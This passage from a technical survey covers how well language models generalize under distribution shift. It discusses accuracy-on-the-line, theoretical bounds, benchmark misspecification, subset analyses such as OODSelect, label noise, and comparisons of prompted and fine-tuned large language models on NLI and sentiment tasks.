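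The standard deviation in the third row is 12 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same method will differ by 13.5 points on average. A researcher who trained one model with a new method and one without it could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the method. Reducing the standard error of a method's mean score to 2 points would take 36 runs.

The word-overlap shortcut fails on so few MNLI training pairs that models with and without it can fit the data about equally well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training reaches one of many such solutions by chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that supports this, in which the runs that handled word overlap well and those that didn't fell into separate basins, which are regions of low training loss with higher loss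 between them.

Scores on other tests vary much less between runs. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SQuAD six times and found negligible differences in effective robustness. They averaged over 15 datasets of mostly ordinary questions, whereas this HANS category tests one habit that the training data does little to correct. Scores in the other five main HANS categories were also reasonably consistent. Repeated runs therefore matter most for narrow challenge sets, where the largest gains also tend to appear.

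### Learning from fewer examples

If spurious correlations come from the ID training data, a model that needs fewer ID examples might learn fewer spurious correlations. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, by Nelson Liu and colleagues, tests this idea. In the paper, one model is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples to reach the same ID score, and more robust if it has a higher OOD score at that ID score. Since two models rarely have exactly the same ID score, the researchers trained each model on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results.

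They tried three changes, all of which improved sample efficiency. The effect on average robustness depended on the task.

| Change | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt during fine-tuning | Better with few examples | Better with few examples | Not tested |
| Larger BERT models | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | Better | Better | No significant change |

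The benefit of prompts disappeared at about 1,000 training examples for inference and 130 for sentiment. Prompting BERT with no training examples gave results on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, so avoiding the ID data did not improve robustness. This differs from the zero-shot results in question answering, but the models and tasks were different.

The average trends again did not hold on every dataset. After training on SST-2, larger models scored higher than smaller ones on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so effective robustness on IMDb fell with model size. The researchers attribute this to IMDb's much longer reviews, saying that larger models handled the extra length no better than smaller ones. In question answering, more pretraining text made no difference on average but helped on medical questions.

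### More recent language models

High effective robustness on one test set is more useful if it carries over to others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it does. The researchers fine-tuned seven openly available language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI. They tested each model repeatedly during training, on the ID dataset and seven others.

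For each OOD dataset d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and calculated how far the actual score was from the prediction at each point t in training:

e_d(t) = OOD_d(t) − f_d(ID(t))

This is effective robustness with a baseline drawn from the model's own training. The correlation between these residuals was then calculated for every pair of OOD datasets. A positive correlation means that when the model does unexpectedly well on one dataset, it tends to do so on the other.

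The correlations followed no consistent pattern. Scores on the same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models didn't have stronger correlations. Final scores also varied between datasets. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%.

Noise probably explains some of this. OPT models stayed close to chance on PAWS, ANLI and WNLI, so their residuals there may be mostly random and could correlate positively or negatively by chance. The largest OLMo2 model scored well above chance on all three after training on either dataset, so its mixed results are more informative. Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining. Their experiments still give good reason to distrust claims of general robustness based on one OOD dataset.

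The overall link between ID and OOD performance persists in newer work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that language models with different pretraining data fell on the same line relating ID to OOD performance after fine-tuning for question answering. The paper suggests that the pretraining datasets may have been too similar to produce separate lines. It also found that the share of questions on which two models agree follows nearly the same line as accuracy, which is useful in practice because measuring agreement on OOD data requires no labels.

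*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) shows why studies should control for ID performance. One of its measures, effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions that a model's internal representations use. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the models' loss on computer code, which served as the OOD data. Controlling for ID loss reduced the correlation to 0.12. Someone who saw only the first correlation might try to improve a model's generalization by changing its effective rank, even though effective rank adds little information about OOD loss beyond what ID loss provides.

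### From many models to one

A tight line across many models is compatible with an unpredictable result for a developer who wants to improve one of them. Suppose OOD scores equal ID scores minus a constant, plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If s is the standard deviation of the ID scores, then

R² = s² / (s² + 3²)

A study that covers models from barely trained networks to the best available might have s = 15, which gives an R² of 0.96. A developer choosing among finished models might have s = 1, which gives an R² of 0.10. The relationship between the scores is the same in both cases, but a one-point ID advantage is a poor guide to OOD performance when chance differences are three times as large.

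The line is more useful for predicting the OOD score of a new model trained in a similar way, and for checking claims about robustness methods. It gives less support to the advice that raising the ID score will raise the OOD score, because the effect depends on how one raises the ID score. More examples from the same source kept image models on the line, but more SQuAD examples lowered the effective robustness of GPT models, and a larger BERT scored higher on SST-2 but not on IMDb. Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether better ID performance is the only or even the best way to improve OOD performance on images. The lack of robustness methods above the line is also not evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

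Changing one thing at a time and retraining gives more direct evidence about cause. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this for pretraining, using more than 6,000 saved versions of language models. They compared loss on general web text with loss on the correct answers to common benchmarks, such as tests of science knowledge and common sense. For models with the same pretraining data, the two losses followed a curve of the form

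L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where E_text and E_test are the lowest losses that models with that pretraining data could reach, and K and κ set the curve's shape. If a change merely moves a model along the curve, it improves test performance only as much as it improves performance on ordinary text. A change that improves generalization beyond that has to produce a new curve.

Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect, nor did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small, with around 420 million weights, and the study had no matched ID and OOD versions of a single task, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on a dataset like MNLI. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.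 On a set of difficult science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

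## What theory and subset analyses say about those correlations

Theorists were studying how source and target errors relate long before anyone plotted hundreds of models. Their best-known result is a bound from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. It covers tasks with two labels, and it applies to every classifier h in a chosen family H, such as all the classifiers that one kind of network can represent:

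err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here err_S(h) and err_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on the source and target distributions. The other two terms are

½ d(S, T) = max over h, h′ in H of |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|

λ = min over h in H of (err_S(h) + err_T(h))

The divergence term measures how much two classifiers' rate of disagreement differs between source and target texts, using the pair of classifiers for which this difference is largest. It depends only on the texts, so researchers can estimate it without target labels. λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can achieve on the two distributions. It is small if one rule works for both and large if the labels conflict. For example, a copy of a dataset with every label reversed has a divergence of 0 from the original, but any classifier's error rates on the two add up to 100%, so λ is 1.

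To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On a target text, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher on target texts than on source texts, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

A large divergence allows a large drop in accuracy but does not imply one, because the maximum includes pairs of classifiers unrelated to the task. For example, a simple classifier could tell SST-2 and IMDb apart perfectly. Suppose H contains one classifier that always answers "positive" and another that answers "positive" for anything resembling SST-2 and "negative" for anything resembling IMDb. These two never disagree on SST-2 and always disagree on IMDb, so the divergence term is 1. For a sentiment model with an error rate of 6.2% on SST-2, the upper bound on its IMDb error rate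 is then 106%, while its actual error rate there was 8.0%.

The bound also doesn't imply a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues note that bounds based on a distance between distributions only limit how far a model's OOD accuracy can be from its ID accuracy. If the limit is 20 points, a model with 80% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%. The image models they tested lay close to a line, often well away from the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Explaining this pattern requires further assumptions about the data.

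### When a straight line should appear

Miller and colleagues propose a simple model, which they call a candidate theory. Each input is a list of d numbers, and the labels y = 1 and y = −1 are equally common. Inputs with label y follow a normal distribution centred on yμ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier multiplies the inputs by weights θ, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If the weights have length 1, its accuracy is

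acc_ID = Φ(θ·μ / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative function of the normal distribution. The shift moves the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the spread by γ. On probit axes, the two accuracies then have the relationship

probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · θ·Δ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second is small if there are many dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With 1,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.03.

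Suppose the shift only doubles the spread, so the slope is ½. A classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy has a probit of 2. The shift halves this to 1, which corresponds to 84.1% accuracy. A classifier with 84.1% ID accuracy falls to 69.1%. All linear classifiers lie on the same line, however they were trained.

This depends on the spread changing by the same factor in every direction. Suppose two classifiers use different but equally informative features, and each has 84.1% accuracy. If the shift triples the noise in the second classifier's feature only, the first stays at 84.1% and the second falls to 63.1%, so their ID accuracy no longer predicts their OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found something similar in photos. Artificial fog gave a nearly perfect line (R² = 0.990), but adding equally strong random noise to every pixel did not. Photos vary much more in some directions than in others,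 so equal noise changes the shape of their distribution as well as its size.

The model also assumes that Δ is unrelated to the classifiers' weights. If the shift weakens a feature that some classifiers rely on more than others, as a change in a spurious correlation does, θ·Δ is no longer small and varies from one classifier to the next.

### Benchmarks that leave shortcuts intact

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a set of lung images in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after making the diagnosis, so a model that looks for tubes would miss untreated patients. Testing the model at a second hospital wouldn't reveal this problem if the patients in that hospital's images had also been treated already.

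Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular OOD benchmarks have this flaw. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test reliance on spurious correlations but its shift doesn't make those correlations harmful. Let f_all be the best ID classifier that uses every feature, and f_core the best one that uses only features with a stable relationship to the label. The benchmark is well specified if

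acc_OOD(f_core) > acc_OOD(f_all)

According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this can happen only if the spurious correlation reverses in the OOD data or its signal becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

An example with two features shows how weak that is. Let the core feature c have a mean of y in both datasets. The spurious feature s has a mean of y in the ID data and my in the OOD data. Both have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that answers with the sign of c + ws has accuracies of

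acc_ID = Φ((1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

acc_OOD = Φ((1 + wm) / √(1 + w²))

The best ID classifier gives both features equal weight (w = 1), and f_core ignores s (w = 0). The benchmark is well specified if (1 + m)/√2 < 1, which means m < 0.41. The spurious correlation can therefore lose more than half its strength and still help.

| Weight on s | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy, m = 0.8 | OOD accuracy, m = 0.2 | OOD accuracy, m = −0.5 |
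|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 63.8 |

With m = 0.8, classifiers with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. With m = 0.2 or −0.5, the order reverses. This is why Salaudeen and colleagues treat accuracy on the line as a warning sign. They also think misspecified benchmarks explain why vanilla training so often performs best.

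However, the classifiers in the table differ only in how much they use s, while real models also differ in how well they recognize the core feature. Suppose a weaker model ignores s but has twice as much noise in its estimate of c, so it scores 69.1% on both datasets. With m = 0.2, the best ID classifier beats it on both, scoring 92.1% ID and 80.2% OOD. A plot of these two models slopes upwards even though the shift has made the shortcut harmful. A line across a very mixed collection of models is therefore only weak evidence that a benchmark is misspecified.

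Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line and only a few are well specified. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious correlation.

Colored MNIST meets the condition if the test digits reverse the link between colour and label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard algorithms had high accuracy on the two domains with the usual link but did poorly on the one where it was reversed. Adding another domain with the usual link didn't fix this, but adding one with a reversed link brought accuracy on the worst domain much closer to the median. A benchmark's difficulty therefore also depends on whether the training data contain an example of the reversal.

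The text dataset in the audit was Civil Comments, and Stanford HAI reports that the team found spurious correlations to be a concern there too. HANS would probably also pass, since the word-overlap shortcut usually works on MNLI but fails on half the HANS pairs. MNLI's unseen genres would probably fail, because the negation shortcut seems to work there too.

### Searching for examples that break the line

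A single OOD dataset can contain some examples on which a shortcut helps and others on which it hurts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduce a method called OODSelect to find the harmful ones:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
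2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Choose S of those examples so that the correlation between the models' ID accuracy and their accuracy on the chosen examples is as low as possible.

There are far too many subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize

correlation + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

where λ is now the strength of a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers repeat this for many values of S. They treat a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the line, and the table shows the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset.

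| Dataset | OOD examples | Correlation on all of them | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
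| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Civil Comments is the only text dataset. The researchers trained 710 models on it, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. The 25,000 figure is approximate because the next size they tried was 50,000, where the correlation was back at 0.98.

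Salaudeen and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, and say their conclusions don't change. That holds for most of the datasets. But the rank correlation is positive in the largest reversed subsets for hospital 5 and PACS, so a few models with extreme scores may explain the apparent reversal there.

### Chance and other explanations

A search over so many subsets could find some with a negative correlation just by chance. The main safeguard is that the researchers chose the examples using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and calculated the correlations in the table on the remaining 20%. A pattern that existed only by chance in the first group of models would mostly disappear in the last.

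They also ran several other checks:

- Random subsets of more than a few dozen examples usually had a strong positive correlation, like the full dataset.
- Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random choice would produce, although the researchers selected each one separately.
- Choosing the examples on one family of image networks and testing on another gave a weaker correlation on the X-rays, but didn't change the conclusion.
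- Choosing the images least similar to the ID data often gave positive correlations, so distance from the training data doesn't identify these examples.

These checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the larger subsets. They don't establish that spurious correlations are the cause, because other patterns would also carry over to new models.

One possible explanation is labelling error, because better models do worse on mislabelled examples. If an example in a two-label task has the wrong label, a model that would recognize the true answer 90% of the time is marked correct only 10% of the time, while a model that would recognize it 60% of the time is marked correct 40% of the time. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was usually near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong. But when almost every model fails, there is little variation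 to correlate. On the hardest 7,500 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.44, which labelling errors could partly explain.

Class balance is another possible explanation, especially for Civil Comments. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic in both the ID and OOD data. Model A labels everything benign, so its accuracy is 90%. Model B correctly labels 60% of toxic comments and 85% of benign ones, so its accuracy is 82.5%. Suppose we then select a subset of 20,000 benign comments that both models label correctly and 5,000 toxic comments, of which model B catches 60%. Model A's accuracy on this subset is 80% and model B's is 92%. The ranking reverses on these 25,000 comments even if neither model uses a spurious feature.

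The example also shows why a subset's size can mislead. The 20,000 benign comments don't affect the order of the models, but they make the subset five times as large as it needs to be. A search for the largest reversed subset will tend to add such examples, so the 47% for Civil Comments is not an estimate of the share of comments on which better models do worse.

The class balance of the X-ray subset was almost the same as that of the full set, with no abnormal finding in 39% and 38% of X-rays respectively. A group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%). The researchers report no such comparison for Civil Comments, so it is unclear what the selected comments have in common.

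The reversal didn't appear when the researchers tested vision-language models without further training. These models' accuracy on the ID data and on the selected images had correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness, because both sets may be equally new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

OODSelect gives good evidence that a strong overall correlation can hide groups of examples on which more accurate models do worse, but much weaker evidence about how common such groups are in text. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, but softened this to "can be" in the conference version.

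Spurious correlations can also mislead researchers who use agreement between models to predict accuracy without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) compares accuracy on different subgroups of the data and finds that a spurious correlation bends the line into a moon shape. Agreement follows a separate moon shape above the one for accuracy, so predictions based on agreement would be too high. Agreement is probably higher because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes.

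### Label noise can reverse the line

Errors in the training labels can have a different effect from errors in the test labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels can turn a positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one.

They used a version of Colored MNIST in which the task is to decide whether a digit is less than 5. They changed some labels at random and trained small networks until the networks fitted every training example, including the wrong ones. The OOD test had no label noise and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when there was little label noise in training, but lower OOD accuracy when there was more.

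The researchers then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images with an added link between region and label. Without label noise, the correlation was positive. It was negative when the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and the networks fitted every label. When networks didn't fit every noisy label, for instance because training stopped early, the correlation was weaker but still positive. Neither the noise nor the link between region and label was therefore enough on its own to make the correlation negative.

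The explanation involves nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. No relevant feature supports a wrong label, so a network that has to reproduce one must rely on nuisance features of the mislabeled example. This does little damage on ID data but can do a lot of harm if the shift changes those features.

Suppose a linear classifier gives a text a score of 2, and any positive score means the right answer. The classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of k nuisance features, and the shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, so the score falls by an average of 0.05k. With 20 nuisance features, the average drop is 1 and the score usually stays positive, but with 100 the average drop is 5 and the score is almost always negative.

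Sanyal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let every nuisance weight have a size between τ and M, let γ be the average shift against those weights, let σ limit the random variation in the shift, and let C be the highest score that the classifier gives any input. If C is at most kτγ, the probability that a correct positive answer becomes wrong is at least

1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

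With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, this guarantees an error probability of at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and at least 99% with 100.

More training data can make this worse, because the same noise rate produces more wrong labels to memorize. In the researchers' simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

The experiments used images and artificial data, so they don't show how often this happens with text. Text datasets contain disputed and wrong labels, but developers usually fine-tune a language model for only a few passes through the data. That may stop the model from memorizing those labels, and the satellite results suggest that the line mostly holds in that case. The practical value of the theory is uncertain for images too. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialized training methods should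 in theory resist label noise better than standard training, but its experiments found no clear evidence that this improves performance in general.

### Shifts in variables that a model can't see

All these analyses need labelled OOD data. When target labels are unavailable, a common approach is to reweight the source data to resemble the target. If a kind of text is three times as common in the target as in the source, each source example of that kind counts three times. The weighted average loss then estimates the loss on the target, if nothing else relevant has changed.

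Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, point out that this condition often fails for text. Some variables, such as who wrote or labelled the text, are not in it, and others are lost when a model turns the text into a list of numbers. Reweighting can adjust only for what those numbers preserve.

Lin and colleagues adapt a result from causal statistics to limit the resulting error. Their worst-case loss is

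adjusted loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data are enough to estimate two of these quantities. σ is the typical error when predicting the model's loss on a text from the text's representation. ν² is the average squared weight, which is large if the target contains many texts that are rare in the source.

The other three depend on the missing variables. C_Y² is the share of the unexplained variation in loss that those variables would account for. C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight. ρ measures the correlation between their effects on the loss and on the weights.

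For example, suppose the adjusted loss is 0.30, σ is 0.5 and ν is 1.5. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1 and ρ is 1, the added term is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.075, so the loss on the target could be as high as 0.375. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.4, it could be 0.60.

Nobody can measure C_Y, C_D or ρ directly, so the bound depends on judgement. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing plausible values by comparison with observed variables. With some target labels, researchers can also work backwards from the actual loss to see how strong the missing variables would have to be. The bound can also serve as a training objective, and minimizing it gave better OOD performance than standard reweighting in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

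The method still requires that every combination of text and hidden variables in the target could also occur in the source. This condition fails if one team labelled all the source data and another team with different rules labelled all the target data, so the bound doesn't cover a complete change of annotators. The bound also becomes very loose if the datasets barely overlap. For a pair as easy to tell apart as SST-2 and IMDb, ν could be enormous, and the worst-case loss would then be about as uninformative as an upper bound of 106% on the error rate.

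## Fine-tuned and prompted large language models on shifted data

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so with a few-shot prompt the shift is between the examples in the prompt and the test item. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so the test item can be out of distribution only relative to the pretraining data.

Drops in score are hard to compare between fine-tuned and prompted models. For example, zero-shot gpt-3.5-turbo did worse on tweets than on Amazon reviews, but it hadn't learned the task from labelled Amazon reviews, so the drop doesn't measure how well such learning transfers. Comparing both kinds of model on the same test set is fairer, although either may have been pretrained on that test set.

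### The 2023 results on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues made this comparison with five models that are now long out of date: T5-3B, T0-3B, LLaMA-7B, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. They prompted each model zero-shot. They also prompted all but T0-3B with examples from the ID dataset, and prompted LLaMA-7B and the two OpenAI models with examples from the OOD dataset's own training data. The table compares the two OpenAI models, given ID examples, to the small T5 and DeBERTa models that Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on the full ID data. The OOD columns are averages over three datasets.

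| Task | Fine-tuned, ID | davinci-003, ID | 3.5-turbo, ID | Fine-tuned, OOD | davinci-003, OOD | 3.5-turbo, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 90.9 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 57.5 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 88.6 | 78.2 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| Natural language inference | 89.4 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 45.5 | 53.2 | 49.5 |
| Named entity recognition | 79.9 | 48.6 | 40.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 43.7 |
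| Extractive question answering | 93.1 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 50.8 | 60.6 | 55.1 |

The fine-tuned models outperformed the prompted large language models on every in-distribution (ID) dataset but usually did worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. On MNLI, an ID dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 89.40 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 68.12. On DynaSent, an OOD dataset, the fine-tuned model scored 47.38 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.18.

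Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that prompted large models should get priority on OOD data is too general. The best prompted model for each dataset beats fine-tuning on 10 of the 15 OOD datasets, but this comparison chooses the model after seeing the results. When prompted with ID examples, text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned models on nine datasets, and gpt-3.5-turbo beat them on seven. Fine-tuning outperformed every prompted model on WANLI, NewsQA and all three OOD datasets for named entity recognition, a task with an awkward output format on which LLaMA-7B always scored below 1 point.

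The prompted models were also much larger than the fine-tuned ones and had more pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompting. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5-3B on MNLI, it averaged 51.9 on the three OOD inference datasets, well above the smaller T5's 45.5 and close to text-davinci-003's 53.2. Much of the prompted model's lead on inference may therefore come from size.

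T5-3B is the only model in BOSS that was both prompted and fine-tuned on the full data. It scored higher when fine-tuned on 13 of the 15 OOD datasets. On the other two, AdvCivil and ContractNLI, the prompted version was probably giving the same answer to every input. But T5-3B is a poor representative of prompting, because its scores with and without examples in the prompt are identical to two decimal places on all 12 datasets for sentiment, toxicity and inference, including 38,905 Amazon reviews. Either the examples never changed an answer or one row of results was copied from the other. BOSS gives good evidence that a large prompted model can beat a small fine-tuned one on shifted data, but very little about which method is better for the same model.

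### How much the examples in a prompt matter

If the shift between a prompt's examples and the test item hurts performance, examples from the target dataset should help. Yuan and colleagues were able to test this on ten OOD datasets. Replacing ID examples with target examples changed the average score by −1.0 points for text-davinci-003, +1.1 for gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.0 for LLaMA-7B. NewsQA was the only dataset on which all three models improved. They suggest that question-answering datasets differ in length and question style, so examples from the target dataset give more precise instructions.

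For prompted models, the target drop is how much the score on the target dataset falls when the examples in the prompt come from the source dataset instead of the target dataset. On average it is about zero. On ANLI, for example, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 49.5 with MNLI examples and 49.7 with ANLI examples. Since the choice of examples made almost no difference, the low score must come from the difficulty of ANLI or the model's general weakness at natural language inference.

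Calderon and colleagues found somewhat larger effects when they prompted nine models with four examples per prompt. Because of the cost, they used only three domains and 600 test examples per task. The table compares GPT-4 with the best fine-tuned model on the same examples. "Home" means that the training or prompt examples came from the test domain. The last two columns give the largest source drop (SD) and target drop (TD).

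| Task | Fine-tuned, home → new | GPT-4, home → new | Fine-tuned, worst SD / TD | GPT-4, worst SD / TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 → 91.7 | 95.2 → 94.7 | 9.6 / 10.2 | 11.0 / 2.0 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 → 89.0 | 87.0 → 86.0 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 6.4 / 3.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 74.4 → 47.2 | 51.0 → 47.9 | 35.3 / 32.4 | 28.9 / 6.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 → 83.5 | 71.0 → 71.1 | 3.1 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 0.8 |

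Averaged over all the models, aspect-based sentiment scores dropped by 23.0 points with fine-tuning and 3.4 with prompting when the domain changed. The difference comes mostly from the source-domain scores, which fine-tuning raised by more than 20 points. That gain disappeared on new domains, where the fine-tuned model scored about the same as GPT-4. In inference and question answering, the fine-tuned model had smaller gains on the source domain but kept nearly all of them, so it also beat GPT-4 on new domains.

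Most of GPT-4's worst source drop, 28.9 points, came from moving to a harder domain, since its worst target drop was only 6.9 points. For prompted models in this task, the difference in difficulty between domains explains 99% of the variation in source drops.

Calderon and colleagues attribute the smaller average drops to weaker "anchoring", because a few examples in a prompt don't adjust the model's weights to the source domain. Consistent with this, adding examples usually raised scores on both the source and new domains but sometimes slightly widened the gap between them.

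### Fine-tuning closed models on SNLI

Neither study fine-tuned the large models that did well with prompts. That experiment is more useful to a developer deciding whether to train an already good general model on labelled data. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) ran it in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They trained each model on 10,000 examples from SNLI, the inference dataset based on image captions. They then compared each fine-tuned model's results, averaged over five runs, with those of the original model prompted with three worked examples.

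| Test data | GPT-4o-mini, prompted → fine-tuned | Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 85.0 → 92.5 | 82.4 → 92.6 |
| MNLI, average of matched and mismatched | 84.9 → 87.1 | 82.8 → 88.4 |
| ANLI, average of three rounds | 66.4 → 59.8 | 72.8 → 66.1 |
| WANLI | 64.9 → 60.6 | 65.4 → 62.6 |
| COPA-NLI (which of two causes or effects is likelier) | 63.6 → 56.2 | 92.3 → 75.8 |
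| INLI, entailments that are only implied | 60.8 → 61.4 | 85.1 → 58.8 |
| INLI, the rest | 87.3 → 80.2 | 84.6 → 85.1 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 73.5 → 71.2 | 72.9 → 71.6 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 84.6 → 72.6 | 72.6 → 73.4 |

Training on SNLI clearly helped the models on MNLI, whose makers collected sentence pairs in much the same way, but it made them worse on most of the other datasets.

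Stacey and colleagues emphasize the average score on six harder test sets (ANLI's three rounds, WANLI, COPA-NLI and the implied part of INLI), which fell after fine-tuning by 5.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 for Gemini. They grouped these sets because the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on them, and choosing datasets by their score after training tends to exaggerate the loss. Averaging all eleven OOD test sets avoids this problem and gives losses of 4.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 for Gemini, which are still substantial next to ID gains of 7 and 10 points.

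Two datasets, the implied part of INLI and COPA-NLI, account for 65% of Gemini's loss on the harder group. In the implied part of INLI, the premise suggests the hypothesis without stating it. Fine-tuning on SNLI may have given Gemini a stricter definition of entailment, in which case some of the 26-point fall is concept shift. Concept shift can't explain the loss on COPA-NLI, where one event is a more likely cause than the other. However, the prompts' worked examples included step-by-step reasoning, while SNLI's training examples contain only sentence pairs and labels. If fine-tuning also stopped the models from reasoning before they answered, that alone could lower their scores on difficult items. A prompted baseline without reasoning would help to separate this effect from the other effects of fine-tuning.

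The amount of training data made little difference. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7 on the harder group after fine-tuning on 5,000 SNLI examples and 59.6 after both 10,000 and 20,000, compared with 64.8 when prompted. More varied data didn't prevent this drop. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from MNLI, whose training set covers five genres, GPT-4o-mini averaged 56.8 on the same six test sets.

The fine-tuned large models did far better than older ones on the harder group. DeBERTa-large, trained on all of the roughly 550,000 SNLI examples, scored 93.1 on SNLI and 48.4 on the harder group, while the fine-tuned Gemini scored 92.6 and 65.9. A developer who chose between them by SNLI score would pick DeBERTa-large, even though it scored 17.5 points lower on the harder group.

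### Recovering part of the loss

Customers can choose the data but not how OpenAI or Google runs the training. Stacey and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 examples and replaced up to 15% of them, in equal numbers for each label they replaced.

Their best way of choosing human-labelled examples was uncertainty sampling. A model that had already trained on SNLI assigned probabilities p to the three labels of each candidate, and they picked the candidates with the highest entropy:

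H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

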